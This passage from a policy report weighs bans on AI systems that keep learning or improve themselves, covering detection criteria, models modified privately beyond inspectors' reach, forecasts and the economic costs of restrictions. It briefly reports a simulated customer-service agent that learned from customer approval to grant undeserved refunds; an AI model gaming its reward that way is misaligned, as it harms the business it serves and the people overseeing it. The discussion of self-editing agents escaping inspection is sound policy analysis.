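| Capability gain | Routine | Growth once small gains add up | Depends on its notes | Growth | Both versions, their scaffolds and unseen questions |
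| Breadth | Routine | Usually routine | Depends on its notes | Depends on its edits | Tests in many fields |
| Spread | Routine | Growth | Routine within one team | Routine in a single copy | Release records |
| Compounding | Routine | Routine | Usually routine | Probably growth | Old versions, a standard task and records of every change |

Only capability gain and compounding reliably separate the fault detector from the self-editing agent, and they are also among the hardest criteria to observe. Storage and computing power are easier to check, but they reflect how a change was made and are poor measures of its effect. Compounding most closely matches the purpose of a ban on self-improvement. But a test for compounding alone would miss a system that someone else made dangerous, so a law concerned with dangerous skills would also need to measure capability.

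### Models on private computers

These tests all assume that an inspector has access to the system. Under the British draft, inspectors could enter a company's premises, examine its records and test its systems, but they could not enter a private home. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it at home. The change might appear in a supplier's records if the person rented a large amount of computing power, but not if they used their own machine.

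Small models on home computers are limited, but a scaffold can help them considerably, and no outside inspector would see the change. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets models with 2 to 4 billion weights complete practical tasks on an ordinary Windows computer. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds in which one lightweight model's results differed by up to 44 points.

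A regulator could instead test the public model with the best public scaffolds and skills. This would show what a private user could easily achieve, but not what someone had achieved with their own notes, edits or training. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for later improvements by taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. Deciding how large the buffer should be is difficult because gains like the Mendel Gödel Machine's are hard to foresee.

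## Why are developers pushing for systems that keep learning, and what would a ban cost?

Many developers want their systems to keep learning after release, because a frozen model repeats its mistakes, never learns how a particular company works and becomes more out of date each month. They disagree about how close anyone is to fixing these problems, and about whether they need fixing. Regulators would have far less to test if developers did not change their systems after release.

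### What a frozen model misses

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for learning on the job. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) called continual learning a "huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Patel had used models to tidy interview transcripts and choose clips to post online, and rated their work five out of ten. A new human assistant might start no better but would improve with feedback, while the model would be back at five the next day.

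Much of what the assistant would learn is not written down anywhere. A company may have its own definition of an active customer, which new staff learn by making mistakes in reports. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tested whether software that answers questions about databases could learn such things. The software checked its answers to practice questions and saved definitions and reporting conventions that would have helped. On 146 other questions, the number it answered correctly rose from 20 to 53. Without a separate check to decide which lessons to keep, it answered only 29 correctly. The gain also depended on having verified answers to the practice questions, which a real company would have to supply.

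A product called "self-learning" may not learn much. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) audited an agent that converts database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. By the end, the agent had saved 311 experiences, one of which was a verified success. Its agreement with the reference conversions had risen from 0.141 to 0.155.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers will soon have used up most of the human-written data that can still improve a strong model, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They want agents to learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. For example, a health assistant would learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion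 of its advice.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. This is good evidence that a system can learn more from its own attempts than from human examples, but weaker evidence for learning after release, because AlphaProof learned in a laboratory where a program could mark every answer correctly, and customers are much less reliable judges.

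Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves would give people fewer chances to intervene and might reason in ways that are harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that kept learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and its users' reactions could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. But relying on users' reactions is risky. In a customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent learned from a customer's approval to give undeserved refunds.

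Another benefit they suggest is that real-world experiments take time, which may naturally slow self-improvement. That is true of drug trials but not of software. The model that Fan and colleagues allowed to rewrite its own weights needed only a few hours on one chip.

### What the advocates have done since

Both researchers now have companies. David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April 2026, a European record. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company had then chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power. By September it was worth $5 billion and had hired six more people with the title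 of co-founder, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. They eventually want to build a model with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

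In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that saved memories do not make today's assistants continual learners, because "their weights never change". The 2025 essay, however, allowed an agent to adapt by any means, including through its context. Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure, still a research plan, would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and would keep adding new units with random weights. Sutton hopes to combine these ideas successfully within the next couple of years.

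Patel's forecast has changed more than the argument behind it. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* says that AI companies pay for special training to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel saw only two possibilities. Either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent. But a company might profit from teaching a model Excel this year even if it expected models to learn Excel unaided three years later, so the spending is little evidence of what the companies expect. By 24 November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), but still maintained that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities.

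### Forecasts and products

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The table shows what had arrived by early December 2026.

| Work | Stage | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
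| OpenAI's memory for ChatGPT | Product | Saves and updates notes about the user |
| Anthropic's memory for Claude agents | Product | Saves notes and reorganises them between sessions |
| Cursor's Composer | Product | Retrains its weights on batches of data from many users |
| Google's Nested Learning and "sleep" methods | Research | Update different weights at different speeds |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Start-up research | Reinforcement learning from the system's own experience |
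| Oak Lab | Start-up research | Aims to update weights continually from one agent's experience |

Douglas's prediction looks wrong unless notes count as a satisfying solution. Composer comes closest among the products, and Javed accepts it as an example of continual learning. But a customer who wants to teach it something specific has to compete with thousands of other users whose data go into the same update.

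Google's Nested Learning research also has further to go than the excitement about it suggested. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just made a model forget a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was solving. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the Nested Learning research, also doubted that the method was enough.

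*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. Continual learning is not listed separately, but a method that solved it could well count as a new paradigm.

Some researchers expect developers to achieve continual learning by retraining faster. In a discussion that 张 (Zhang) summarised in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), three of them predicted that the time between new models would shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. They thought no one would have really solved continual learning until then. A rule that treated every new release as a separate model would then cover thousands of models a year from one company.

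### The overhang argument

In AI forecasting, an overhang is unused potential that one more advance could release. Today's models already hold more knowledge than any person, can use tools, and do work for enormous numbers of people. If they mainly lack the ability to learn from that work, a method that let them do so could make them all more capable within weeks. Limits on training new, larger models would do little to prevent this, because the improvement would happen in models already in use.

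The argument is stronger if copies can share what they learn. Suppose that 10,000 copies of an agent each learn one useful lesson a day. An employee who learned one lesson on each of 250 working days a year would need

10,000 ÷ 250 = 40 years

to learn as many. Transformer suggests that a single model of this kind could in theory learn every job in the digital world.

Many of the 10,000 lessons would be duplicates, however, and many would concern one company's files. Putting the rest into the weights is also difficult. In the discussion that 张 summarised, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that trains models, said that ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. In on-policy distillation, a model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because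 it changes the weights very little, but this also means it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again with new base models.

It may also be impossible to add the missing ability to existing models. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with Oak Lab's methods, because a model must learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. In that case, the advance would arrive with a new generation of models, and there would be no overhang in existing ones.

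That obstacle may not apply to other methods. Google's Nested Learning researchers converted an existing Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights by replacing some of its frozen layers with layers that update at several speeds, then training it on 15 billion more tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, this took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or a fourteenth of the amount that states would have to report under MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty's restrictions on research would be more likely to stop such work than its limits on computing power.

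Continual learning could also arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, and developers have extended it since. An early system might learn on the job slowly, or only in a few kinds of work, which would give competitors and regulators time to react. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects AI to speed up engineering enormously within a few years without making models dramatically different in nature.

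A series of partial advances seems more likely than a sudden jump, since every method so far has had serious limits. But some overhang, or unused capability in existing models, plainly exists. The Mendel Gödel Machine got far more out of a frozen model by rewriting only its scaffold, and other released models may have just as much room for improvement.

### What factories would lose

Factories provide some of the clearest evidence of what a broad ban would cost. A November 2026 study at Bosch, the German engineering company, covered 25 product configurations and five years of data, and reported that continual learning reduced cost indicators by more than 40%. These indicators measure only part of a company's costs, so the products did not necessarily become 40% cheaper to make. A rule that froze every model at release would prevent such savings while giving the public almost no protection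 from superintelligence.

Models used in factories need updating because machines wear and suppliers and products change. In chip production, software can estimate the properties of a silicon wafer from sensor readings, so manufacturers don't have to measure every wafer. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that production conditions drift over time, and tested a model with two small adapters that adjust it for each wafer. The model had the best average rank among the methods compared on two real datasets. An engineer could not approve an adjustment for every wafer, so a ban that required individual approval would rule out this model, as would a ban on all adaptation.

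A broad ban could also stop systems meant to prevent accidents from continuing to learn. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail and keeps learning from the robot's attempts. In simulation, it ranked likely failures better than a monitor that did not keep learning in four of five sets of tests, although its advantage in the main set was statistically uncertain. It also did better on recordings of real robots after researchers changed the task or the robot's software without signaling the change to the monitor.

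But updating does not always help. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested ways to update the software that plans a self-driving car's movements and found none that measurably improved on the original planner. *InCLAD* (2026), which presents a benchmark for systems that inspect factory products, warns that a continually updated inspector can accumulate errors unless someone carefully monitors changes in production. A ban would therefore do less harm than the best results suggest, because companies would have rejected some of the forbidden updates anyway.

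Requiring human approval need not eliminate the savings either. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes plastics plants that retrain their control models automatically. At one plant, operators rejected 23% of the control policies the system proposed over six months, though that figure comes from only 15 policies and the company's own records. A conventional controller kept production running when a new model was taking over or when operators were uncomfortable with a model's settings.

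### Who would pay under the actual proposals

Most of the proposals would leave these factory systems alone. MIRI's computing limits are far above what a small industrial model needs, ControlAI says its plan would not affect most innocuous software, and the British draft requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk. The Beijing red line has no exemption for narrow systems, but a company could still retrain a model if an engineer approved the change and helped to make it. The automatic adjustments for each wafer might not be allowed, because the text is unclear on whether one approval can cover all of them. The Bosch result is therefore a weak argument against a ban aimed at general-purpose systems, though it is a strong one against a ban on all adaptation, which hardly anyone has proposed.

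The larger cost would fall on companies that use general-purpose agents. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) tested KEEL, a system that builds up and checks a store of knowledge for an agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, KEEL raised the share of tasks completed from 44.0% to 65.7%, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $0.19 to $0.80. The cost of each completed task therefore rose from

$0.19 ÷ 0.440 ≈ $0.43

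to

$0.80 ÷ 0.657 ≈ $1.22.

A customer who could just try again after a failure might prefer the cheaper agent. For work where a failure wastes an hour of somebody's time, the extra 79 cents would be well worth paying, and a ban that covered KEEL's store of knowledge would be expensive. Some companies could reduce the loss by paying people to write the agent's skills, which the proposals allow.

These estimates leave out the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for, such as new drugs and materials. If Silver and Sutton are right, missing out on those discoveries would be the greatest loss from a ban, but nobody can yet estimate its size. The benefit of a ban is also uncertain, since nobody can calculate how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

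### Draw the line now or later?

People inside the industry are also calling for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

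That request covers learning after deployment only when an AI system is doing the development. It would be relevant to Irregular's agent, which retrained its own model, but not to the support assistant's nightly job or to notes about a team's database. The signatories asked for the means to slow development, not for a ban on products that learn.

Commercial pressure could make a later ban unenforceable. If thousands of shops come to depend on assistants that update every night, freezing those assistants would make them worse within months, and the shops would demand exemptions. AI companies that profit from a fast, personal feedback loop between users and their systems would resist too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, has warned that such a loop could have dystopian results, Transformer reports. By the time a ban came, people would also have many more learning agents on private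 computers, where inspectors could not find them.

The same facts support acting early. Products that learn today mostly save notes or retrain in batches that an operator controls. Hardly anyone depends on more autonomous methods, such as models that rewrite their own weights, so restricting them would disrupt few customers now, though it might disrupt more in five years.

The effect of delaying a ban depends on where the learning takes place. Cursor could stop its five-hour training cycle and keep selling the current version of Composer, and it could still do so in 2030 if a law required it. Waiting makes this kind of rule more expensive to obey but not much harder to enforce. Delay makes enforcement harder for methods that spread as files, because no government can recall every copy of a self-editing scaffold once it is public, and each month adds to the number in circulation.

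Acting early is also risky, because drafters may restrict the wrong thing. A rule written in 2024 to stop models from changing their weights would have missed the Darwin Gödel Machine a year later and forbidden small, harmless updates in factories. The case for early restrictions is therefore strongest for general-purpose agents that choose and install their own improvements, because few products would be affected and a published method could not be withdrawn. There is almost no risk in waiting to regulate a factory model that an engineer retrains.
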